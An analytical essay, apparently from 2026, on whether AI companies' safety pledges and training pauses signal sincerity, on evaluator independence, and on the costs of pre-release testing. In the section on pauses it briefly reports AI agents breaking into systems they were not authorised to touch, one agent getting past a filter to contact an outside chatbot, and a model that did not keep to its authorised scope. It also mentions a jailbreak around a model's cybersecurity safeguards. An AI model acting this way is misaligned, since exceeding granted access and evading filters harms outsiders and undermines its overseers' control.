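More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose any limits on access. Developers could do all of this without a law, but a voluntary promise gives evaluators little protection if a developer breaks it.

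Charlie Bullock thought Anthropic's draft bill needed a licensing system for evaluators. Licensing would let a government set minimum standards for skill and conflicts of interest, and remove evaluators that failed to meet them. But a licensed evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract could still be lenient with that developer. Licensing would work better if the regulator also assigned evaluators to developers.

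Some proposals rely on competition instead. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private regulators and require companies to buy their services. The regulators would compete but lose their licences if they failed to achieve results the government had set. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a voluntary version, in which developers that accept oversight from a licensed private body gain some protection from lawsuits when customers misuse their models.

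Competition among AI regulators might produce better methods than a single agency would, but it could also produce leniency. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a company is to repay its debts and are usually paid by that company. As a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two established agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. A government could punish lenient AI regulators only if it could recognise leniency before a disaster. That would be difficult with catastrophic risks, since lax and strict regulators might both go years without a disaster.

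Public testing institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do not compete for customers, but they need money to attract the same scarce researchers. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion of Amodei's first essay, mentions $10 million for the American institute, a fraction of what METR raised in six months. It also raises the idea of "jury duty for AI researchers". Drafting experts for short periods could enlarge the pool, though many would presumably work for competing developers.

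A public institute would answer to politicians instead of companies. After its clashes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, Anthropic could reasonably fear an unfair report from an American agency. Britain's institute is further from those disputes but, like METR, it can enter an American company's offices only by invitation.

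## Have the companies kept promises that cost them something?

Companies can easily issue warnings and pledges they don't mean, so people on every side of the dispute look for a costly signal, an act that is evidence of sincerity because it requires a sacrifice an insincere actor would not want to make. The economist Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 with the example of education. A degree can be evidence to an employer that a worker is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able students find it easier to finish.

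Suppose a precaution costs an AI company C and brings it a benefit B, such as goodwill, easier hiring or fewer lawsuits. A company that cares only about profit takes the precaution if B is greater than C. A company that also cares about preventing harm, and values that at S, takes it if B + S is greater than C. An outsider can tell the two apart only when C lies between B and B + S. If a delay costs $100 million and earns $150 million of goodwill, both companies delay. If the goodwill is worth only $50 million, the first company does not delay, but the second does if it values preventing the harm at more than $50 million.

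Outsiders can rarely measure any of these amounts, and the relevant ones are those the company expected when it acted. A precaution is weak evidence of sincerity if customers or lawyers would have demanded it anyway. A company that skips a costly precaution may still be sincere, because it may think the precaution would achieve little.

### Scores for the promises of 2023

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, such as testing models, sharing information about dangers and protecting model weights from theft. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each company had met them in documents it had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company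 on every indicator. They agreed 75.6 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

| Company | Indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was 53 percent, but scores varied widely between promises. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share non-public information with the government, and only those two had tested for all the dangers the commitments listed. The average for protecting model weights, which is expensive and invisible to customers, was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. The highest average, 92 percent, was for labelling AI-generated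 sound and images, but half the companies made no models of that kind and so met most of the indicators automatically.

These scores seem to fit the view that companies mostly kept the promises that were good for business. But a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft. The high scores are also hard to interpret, because a company that was already testing its models in 2023 could keep its promise to test them at no extra cost. Wang and colleagues could not tell which practices the commitments had changed.

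For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. On a scale from 0 to 4.3, Anthropic averaged 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity, was a D+.

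These grades also depend heavily on what companies disclose. The reviewers had to assume that official reports were true, and the institute acknowledges that it can be hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators reward companies for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, a cause the institute campaigns for. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that several reviewers are well known for warning about advanced AI. Mistral complained to Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers add their own safeguards.

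The index is more useful for tracking one company over time than for comparing companies that disclose different amounts. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to a stated level of danger.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic made the best-known of these pledges. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorted models into levels of danger and required stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic originally said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safeguards could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, also describes the old policy as a commitment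 to pause.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the previous version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0 (2026), which lists what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do. A separate list sets out what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic wrote of these measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but promised to follow them when it could be confident that the other relevant developers were doing the same.

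The company mainly argued that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful one stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post published with the policy. Its tests had proved too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial did not settle whether they were dangerous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Federal politics had also turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND, for example, considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible". The company also cited "heightened competition"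 in a statement to Business Insider, relayed by Firstpost.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments and would now release a model whenever it was satisfied by its own arguments. He credited the company with putting its earlier safeguards in place and getting competitors to write frameworks. Tech Trenches' blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* gives its verdict in its title. It notes that after dropping the pledge, Anthropic raised money at a higher valuation than OpenAI's, filed to sell shares, and only then warned that AI might be getting too dangerous to keep building.

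Anthropic had dropped a promise before. In 2023 it said it would define the safeguards for its fourth level of danger by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released its first model at the third level without defining those safeguards. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

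In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity defended the 2026 change, noting that the company could always revise the policy and that the text had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a fair answer to the accusation of bad faith, but it also means the original pledge was always a weak signal, since a company risks little by promising to stop if it can withdraw the promise when stopping becomes expensive.

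Anthropic wrote that it had introduced its third-level safeguards at reasonable cost, and that it was changing the policy before it reached the higher levels. So it withdrew the commitments that might have been very expensive before anyone could see whether it would keep them. A sincere company could have done the same if it believed that stopping while others continued would achieve nothing. Anthropic also points out that it could have kept the old wording and defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily. An insincere company would probably have preferred that, because it would have attracted less criticism.

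The new policy requires more of Anthropic in some ways. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months and, in some circumstances, let outsiders review it. METR criticised one report after such a review. Anthropic also sets itself goals, such as logging all its critical development work, but calls them "nonbinding but publicly-declared". The same month, Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, resigned. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* quotes him as saying that people there constantly faced pressure to "set aside what matters most".

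### OpenAI's framework and its testing times

OpenAI had allowed itself a similar exception ten months earlier, when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to make it only if the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute also want OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the internal group that advises on safety, a power that lets those leaders decide how far the framework restrains them.

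The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers just days to look for dangers in its newest models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities had emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. It did not break a promise, because it had not promised any minimum testing period. Automated tests can cover in hours what once took people weeks, but they help least with dangers nobody has thought to test for.

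A story about Anthropic from the same winter gives the opposite impression. Realtid's *Lämnade OpenAI*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that days before the planned launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety team warned that the model might give dangerously detailed instructions for biological weapons. Amodei told the team to take as long as they needed, and the model proved less risky than they had feared. This is one episode, and a short launch delay is a smaller sacrifice than a delay in training.

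OpenAI moved resources towards its main product in the following months. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) cites ten current and former employees who said that the company had favoured ChatGPT over experimental research, and that researchers outside language models often could not get enough computing power to test their ideas. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said foundational research still received most of the company's computing power. The dispute was about long-term research in general, not safety in particular, but it shows that commercial pressure favoured ChatGPT before the summer's incidents.

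### What the companies held back in 2026

The companies gave up more in 2026 than in any earlier year. Reinforcement learning, which appears in the table, comes after pretraining and rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

| When | What the company held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: public release of Claude Mythos Preview | About two months, until it released a version with more safeguards |
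| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic: some training of unreleased models, and new product features | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI: other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| September | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
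| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January |
| November | Anthropic: using a new model to improve later ones | 14 days, as a trial |

Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, because it considered the model too dangerous for the public. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether "most dangerous" was becoming a way to advertise "most powerful", and whether Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Fear of lawsuits could also explain the limited release, since a customer could have used the model to break into a bank.

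All of these are plausible, and the restriction did not last long. The Next Web reports that on June 1 Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares, on June 5 it called on leading developers to slow down together, and on June 9 it released Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests and topped every major benchmark. Anthropic did not contradict itself, because it had not promised to slow down alone. But a profit-seeking company might also have chosen two months of limited sales with a great deal of publicity.

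A company that withholds a model can still use it. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) relays an Axios report from November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubt their best internal models can be safely released, and that some would keep future ones for internal use. Parekh also points to the cost of serving such models. A 36-hour research run might use 31 million tokens, worth about $1,250 at the highest list prices, while a $200 monthly subscription allows roughly 3 million tokens in the same time. If few customers would pay the full price, the company loses little by withholding the model, and its own researchers still get the model's help, which may be worth more than the sales.

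### Pauses after the break-ins

The pauses in August and September all followed incidents in which the companies' own agents broke into, or tried to get into, systems they should have left alone. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic paused some training after two incidents that came to light in late July. OpenAI paused after the Hugging Face attack, and again in September after one of its agents got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot.

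A company with no concern for humanity would also stop, at least briefly, if its software were attacking strangers, because it could face lawsuits and criminal investigations, and its customers would hesitate to give such agents access to their own systems. David Sacks made much the same point when he said that slowing down to make models reliable was good business. These pauses are therefore weak evidence of a company's motives, though hiding the problem and carrying on would have revealed a good deal about them.

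Anthropic's response went somewhat further than damage control required. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, gave pretraining researchers safety and security work, and stopped developing new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its usual work. Tying the return to a standard instead of a date is a good idea, because the company cannot know in advance how long the work will take. But Anthropic wrote the criteria and decided when the teams had met them.

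Neither company stopped for long. Anthropic disclosed its pause on 31 August and released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day, as 9to5Mac reported. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and, according to AFP, began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. OpenAI's second pause, in September, also covered running its most capable models with tools, which is how its staff use them for research. The competitive disadvantage OpenAI reported was probably real, but an agent had just got past its safeguards, so continuing would have harmed the company too.

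GPT-6.1 Astra is a harder case. OpenAI decided on 28 September to halt its release because of concerns raised by the company's researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. Such an agent is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so an ordinary software company might also have held it back. But OpenAI had already paid to train the model, and it gave up the sales while competing with Anthropic for investors. Publicity is an unlikely motive, because the news came from the Wall Street Journal rather than an OpenAI announcement.

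Both companies were then planning to sell shares to the public, which could have encouraged either speed or caution. A strong new model would have impressed investors, while an accident weeks before the sale could have ruined it. The companies also kept competing between the pauses. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes how OpenAI's researchers set an internal model to work on a famous mathematical problem after hearing rumours that Anthropic had already solved it.

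### Anthropic's six weeks

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is harder to explain. He said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it, and that it could last beyond January if safety work went badly. He called the six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead over its nearest rival, the delay would use up half of it.

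UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* lists two other delays from the same essay. Anthropic had postponed some launches while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and had delayed full internal use of one advanced model for more testing and monitoring. The second delay is better evidence of sincerity. Customers cannot misuse an internal model, so Anthropic gave up some of the model's help without reducing its risk of being sued over a customer's actions. It might still have been protecting its own systems.

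The 14-day wait is a small sacrifice of the same kind, since Anthropic loses only two weeks of the new model's extra help. The trial may show whether the longer wait that Anthropic wants the law to require is practical, but almost any company could do the same with little loss.

The six-week delay also has some commercial value. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Any company about to train a very expensive model would want to stop competitors and foreign governments from stealing it. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from training and running models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it is moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. Their time is scarce,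 so this is a real sacrifice. How far it shows concern for the public depends on how many of them study alignment and how many protect trade secrets, and a combined total doesn't show that split.

The cost of the delay also depends on how Anthropic uses its computing power. If Anthropic pays the non-cancellable 80 percent of its $518 billion in computing commitments evenly over ten years, six weeks of payments come to nearly $5 billion. The delay would be extremely expensive if the chips sat idle, but Anthropic can use them to serve paying customers. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) also notes that smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time.

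Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81 billion, and Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. A cynic would say that the company waited until it had the money. If so, it misjudged investors. Times Leader's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, a gain of around $150 billion for a company worth about $1 trillion. The rise may have had other causes, but shareholders did not visibly punish Anthropic for slowing down, which weakens the claim that it made a large financial sacrifice.

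The METR staff now working inside Anthropic could in principle confirm that the company had planned to start in November. If they did, the delay would be moderately good evidence of sincerity, because its main effect is to lose Anthropic time against rivals, and companies have always given that loss as their reason for not slowing down alone.

### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic's clearest sacrifice of the year came early in 2026, when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions because it objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It lost the contract, and the Pentagon banned it. Anthropic could expect the refusal to hurt its business, since the government is a large customer and can also take its products off the market, as the Commerce Department did in June.

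The refusal turned out to have benefits. DT Next's *For OpenAI’s Altman, Anthropic’s Amodei competition getting deeply personal* reports that Anthropic's app rose to first place in Apple's App Store after OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic's expected revenue for the year had reached $19 billion, up from $9 billion the year before, though mostly because thousands of businesses had signed up. A profit-seeking company could have hoped for goodwill, but it would have been reckless to count on that goodwill outweighing a quarrel with the government. The refusal therefore passes the test better than any of the pauses. It shows that Anthropic will defend some limits on how customers use its models, but it doesn't show that the company would give up its place at the frontier. The institute's reviewers still criticised Anthropic's other military work.

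Before these events, the technology editor Reed Albergotti had reached a similar view of the people involved, writing in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Jack Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also reported an objection from Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that Anthropic's employees were genuinely worried but thought this made the company's mission hypocritical. Shapira argued that if the people most afraid of AI are building it, everyone else will feel entitled to build it too.

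Some of Anthropic's old supporters now feel the same way. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a newly listed company losing allies in the movement that helped create it. Shapira's objection would stand even if every delay in 2026 had been sincere and expensive, because the company meant to carry on after each one. In its draft prospectus, quoted by Common Dreams, the company told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of product launches was inherent to staying at the frontier.

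## How much delay do safety measures cause, and at what cost?

A safety measure can delay a model's release or the training of its successor, but it causes no delay if the testing fits into time the company needed anyway. People who warn of a "DMV for AI" rarely say how many days of delay they expect, but several cases from 2026 give some idea.

### How long testing takes now

OpenAI gave testers about six months with GPT-4 and, by 2025, only days with some newer models. GPT-5.6 fell in between. Telegraph India's *Sol searching* reports that OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" looking for the model's weaknesses before announcing it in June 2026. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of chip time on an automated search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Such a search can easily be divided among many chips, so ten thousand could finish it in about 70 hours, at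 a cost of about $1.4 million if each chip-hour is assumed to cost $2. Tests that depend on people are much harder to speed up. Anthropic's laboratory trial on biological weapons took so long that more powerful models were available before it ended.

Anthropic held back Mythos for longer than any government has held back a model. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic withheld it from general release between February and June, and that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

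Government testing has been quicker so far. On 26 June, OpenAI said it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request (The News International, *OpenAI delays public launch of GPT-5.6 amid US government vetting*, 2026). The public release came 13 days later, on 9 July (Moon, *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, 2026). In that time, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran extra tests, and the Commerce Department then cleared the launch (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*). OpenAI complained that the delay kept its best tools from developers and businesses. There are no comparable public figures for how long Britain's institute takes.

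The government can also interrupt a model after its release. Anthropic's Fable 5 went offline on 12 June, three days after its launch, because Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that got round some of its cybersecurity safeguards. It returned on 1 July. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) explains that Anthropic added a second program instead of retraining the model. The program recognises prompts that use the jailbreak and sends them to an older model. Anthropic says this stops the jailbreak in more than 99 percent of tests.

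Anthropic objected more to the standard than to the weeks of delay. According to Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026), the company said that other public models could find the same flaws, and that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every company that way. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the reasoning is sound. Nobody has built a frontier model that resists every jailbreak, so an agency that required one would block releases indefinitely, however fast its testers worked.

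### Which laws make developers wait

American federal law doesn't make frontier developers wait before releasing a model. Representative Lori Trahan, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, said that no federal law governs how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful systems. The 30-day reviews in Trump's June order are voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that the order's third section rules out using it to require licences, clearance or permits.

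The 30-day wait is a maximum and applies only to models that pass a classified threshold. But Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) observes that the voluntary process seems meant to achieve much the same result as compulsory approval. The agencies finished the detailed framework in August, but the White House still had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Unpublished rules are harder for developers to plan around than a month's wait.

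California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, but they can publish both on the same day. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but they also don't have to wait for permission to release a model. The Act requires checks before the sale of AI systems for high-risk uses such as hiring, but those duties do not yet apply.

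China comes closest to what Sacks fears. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. In practice this means getting its approval first, so Chinese developers also have to wait for their government. Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the public only at the end of August. The process covers political speech as well as safety, so it is a poor model for anyone worried about censorship.

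### Drugs and aircraft

In June, Amodei wrote that frontier models should go through rigorous testing, as cars, aeroplanes and drugs do, Axios reported. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, his main template is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which inspects new aircraft designs before they carry passengers.

Exact copies of these systems would be very slow. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on most new drugs within about twelve months of receiving an application, or eight if the drug has priority. The company has usually spent years on human trials before it applies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says that certifying a new type of aircraft typically takes five to nine years, though most of that time goes into design work and flight tests rather than waiting for approval.

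| Check | What has to wait | Length |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's extra tests of GPT-5.6 | Public release | 13 days |
| Trump's June order (voluntary) | Release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days |
| Amodei's proposed speed limit | Using a model to improve its successors | 60 to 90 days, extendable |
| FDA review of a new drug | Sale | About 8 to 12 months |
| FAA certification of a new aircraft type | Entry into service | 5 to 9 years |

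The economist Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's at Chicago, made the best-known attempt to measure the cost of drug approval. Under a 1938 law, an American company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept objecting to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. The scandal led Congress in 1962 to end automatic approval and require companies to prove that new drugs worked.

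*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that the number of new drugs fell from roughly 40 a year before the law to about 16 afterwards. If the law had mainly kept out useless drugs, doctors should have become less likely to stop prescribing new drugs after trying them. Peltzman found little sign of this, and estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescription drugs.

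Peltzman's estimate has problems because some of the fall in new drugs had other causes. New drugs were already becoming scarcer before 1962, and later researchers found that drug research also became less productive in Britain, though less sharply. Still, he identified a harm that is easier to miss than the harm from a bad drug, because patients don't know they would have benefited from a drug that never appeared.

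Later work suggests that an agency can sometimes speed up its reviews without doing more harm than good. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, hire more reviewers and work to deadlines, and typical review times fell from about two years to just over one. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the loss at 56,000 years at most, even when they attributed all the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew to the change.

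However, deadlines may have caused safety problems. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were later withdrawn for safety reasons and given severe warnings more often than other drugs. FDA officials disputed some of the data. If the pattern is real, an AI agency would do better to hire enough testers than to promise deadlines it cannot meet.

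A long review does not guarantee safety. The FAA took about five years to certify the Boeing 737 MAX and let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

Kahn replied to Sacks that regulated industries can thrive. Drugs and aircraft are a harder test of that claim than restaurants, because regulators can keep a drug or an aircraft off the market. Both industries are large and profitable, so requiring approval doesn't have to ruin an industry. But this doesn't answer Peltzman, because drug companies can prosper while patients wait too long. Boeing and Airbus also make nearly all large passenger jets, largely because designing one is so expensive. Kahn quotes Amodei as saying of regulation that "it's complicated and really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of".

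### Why software is different

Drugs and aircraft change slowly, but Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. At that rate, four or five new versions would appear during one standard drug review. An agency that reviewed each version separately would approve models that were already out of date, so a law would have to define which changes are large enough to need a new review. Anthropic's June framework partly avoids the problem by calling for a risk report at least every six months, regardless of what the company has released.

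Companies can also repair software after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, whereas no one can change a drug after a patient has taken it. This is a reason to tolerate more uncertainty before releasing a model, provided the developer does not publish the weights. But even a closed model can reach hundreds of millions of people within days, while a new drug reaches patients gradually, so a flaw in the model may do a lot of damage before anyone notices.

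Regulators have some experience with products that keep changing. Since 2022, US law has let makers of medical devices, including AI software, get advance approval for specified future changes. A model developer might get similar approval to add safeguards or make small improvements without a new review. New abilities would be harder to specify in advance, because developers often don't know what a larger model will be able to do until they have trained it.

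In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that AI companies should develop safety rules more like software, publishing rough commitments early and revising them often. He wrote the article for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and later joined Anthropic, whose president is his wife. Nuclear power and other mature industries base detailed risk assessments on long experience, and Karnofsky thinks AI could easily take decades to reach that point. Rules that arrive too soon may be badly designed and obstruct progress, but waiting too long leaves people exposed.

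His approach would cause little delay at first, but it works only if companies learn from small failures before they have a large one. It also lets a company revise a commitment when keeping it becomes expensive, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. If a legislature let an agency update the technical standards instead, the rules would stay flexible but companies couldn't loosen them on their own.

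### What a 90-day wait would do

A hypothetical developer that produces a new generation of models every 180 days completes four generations in 720 days. A second developer that must also stop work for 90 days in each generation completes 720/270, or about 2.7, in the same period.

A company would rarely stop all work during the wait. It could write code, collect data and repair its tests. If 60 of the 90 days overlapped with work it had to do anyway, each generation would take 210 days and the company would complete 3.4 generations in 720 days. If the wait applied only to public release, the company could start training the next generation immediately. It would then finish all four generations in 720 days, and the fourth would go on sale on day 810.

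Amodei's proposed wait would restrict using a new model to improve its successors, but not selling it. The company could continue that work with its older models, so it would lose the extra speed the new one would provide.

If research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of *w* days delays the company's research by *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days. The Associated Press reported that METR thought AI was much of the reason Anthropic's development had roughly doubled in speed within a year. If AI caused all of the doubling and two model generations contributed equally, each generation would make research about 1.4 times as fast, and a 90-day wait would delay research by about 26 days. The company would complete 3.5 generations in 720 days.

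If a future model made research ten times as fast, the same wait would delay the company by 81 days, and it would complete only 2.8 generations. The rule would therefore have little effect while AI helps only modestly, but a much larger one as AI takes over the work. The earlier example of ten generations counted every day of the wait as lost, so it applies to a time when the older models can contribute almost nothing.

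Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability. By the same formula, if a 90-day wait adds 26 days of delay per generation, it would take about 14 generations, or nearly eight years, to delay a given level of capability by one year. Even at 81 days per generation, it would take more than three years. A shorter build time would change these figures, and an agency could lengthen the wait, but most of the extra time Amodei wants would probably have to come from his other proposal, to block models whose safety has not kept pace.

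### The lead over China

Sacks said in June that every month counts in the race with China, so these days of delay may also hurt the US strategically. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the gap because American companies often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

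Suppose China is seven months behind and produces a new generation of models every 180 days, whatever the Americans do. If American developers lost 90 days per generation, China would catch up in about 21 months. If they lost 26 days, it would take about four and a half years. Sacks is right that waiting could use up the lead, but how fast depends on what the company is allowed to do while it waits.

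The assumption that China would keep its speed is also doubtful. Chinese developers learn from American models through distillation, buy training material more cheaply a few months after American companies have paid full price, and copy methods that have already worked. Leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that this would give the Americans a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation reduces that lead by about half.

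ChinaTalk concludes that a longer wait before release would probably preserve the American lead. If American companies held back each model for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait that much longer to learn from it. Limits on computing power or on using AI to automate research, such as Amodei's speed limit, would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

These estimates are rough. The argument is strongest if Chinese companies depend heavily on access to American models, but Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to end that access. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' full reasoning, together with other defences, has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If those defences last, delaying releases would slow China less, though the American lead should also grow. Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around the defences.

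Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that a country should not give up safety rules to stay ahead in AI. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If rivals can catch up that quickly, he argues, it makes no sense to sacrifice lasting protection for a temporary lead.

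That figure dates from early 2025, and it measures the gap in test scores, not how many months apart the models are. Easy tests can make two models look close even when one is much better at long tasks. Epoch's average also shows that an overall lead can last even though rivals soon match each particular model, because the leader keeps improving its models. Abiri's point about rapid copying is a problem for advocates of delay too. If Chinese developers can match a dangerous model within seven months, an American company that holds one back gives everyone else at most a few months to prepare.

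Abiri also disputes that rules slow innovation. He cites research suggesting that environmental standards push companies towards better technology and usually do little harm to their competitiveness. He credits such standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. Clear rules can also help AI companies, since business customers may be more willing to buy a product that has passed an independent test. But the environmental evidence is more relevant to safety standards than to Amodei's speed limit, because exhaust limits affect what a carmaker builds, while a waiting period makes a company pause.

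Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He also notes that the major companies already test their models before release. Compulsory testing would delay those companies only by the time that government tests take beyond their own.

### Benefits postponed and harm that cannot be undone

When a model is delayed, customers still have the previous one. While GPT-5.6 was on hold, most people could use GPT-5.5, so all they lost was 13 days of the newer model's improvements. Those improvements may matter little to someone writing emails but a lot to a scientist whose problem only the newer model can solve.

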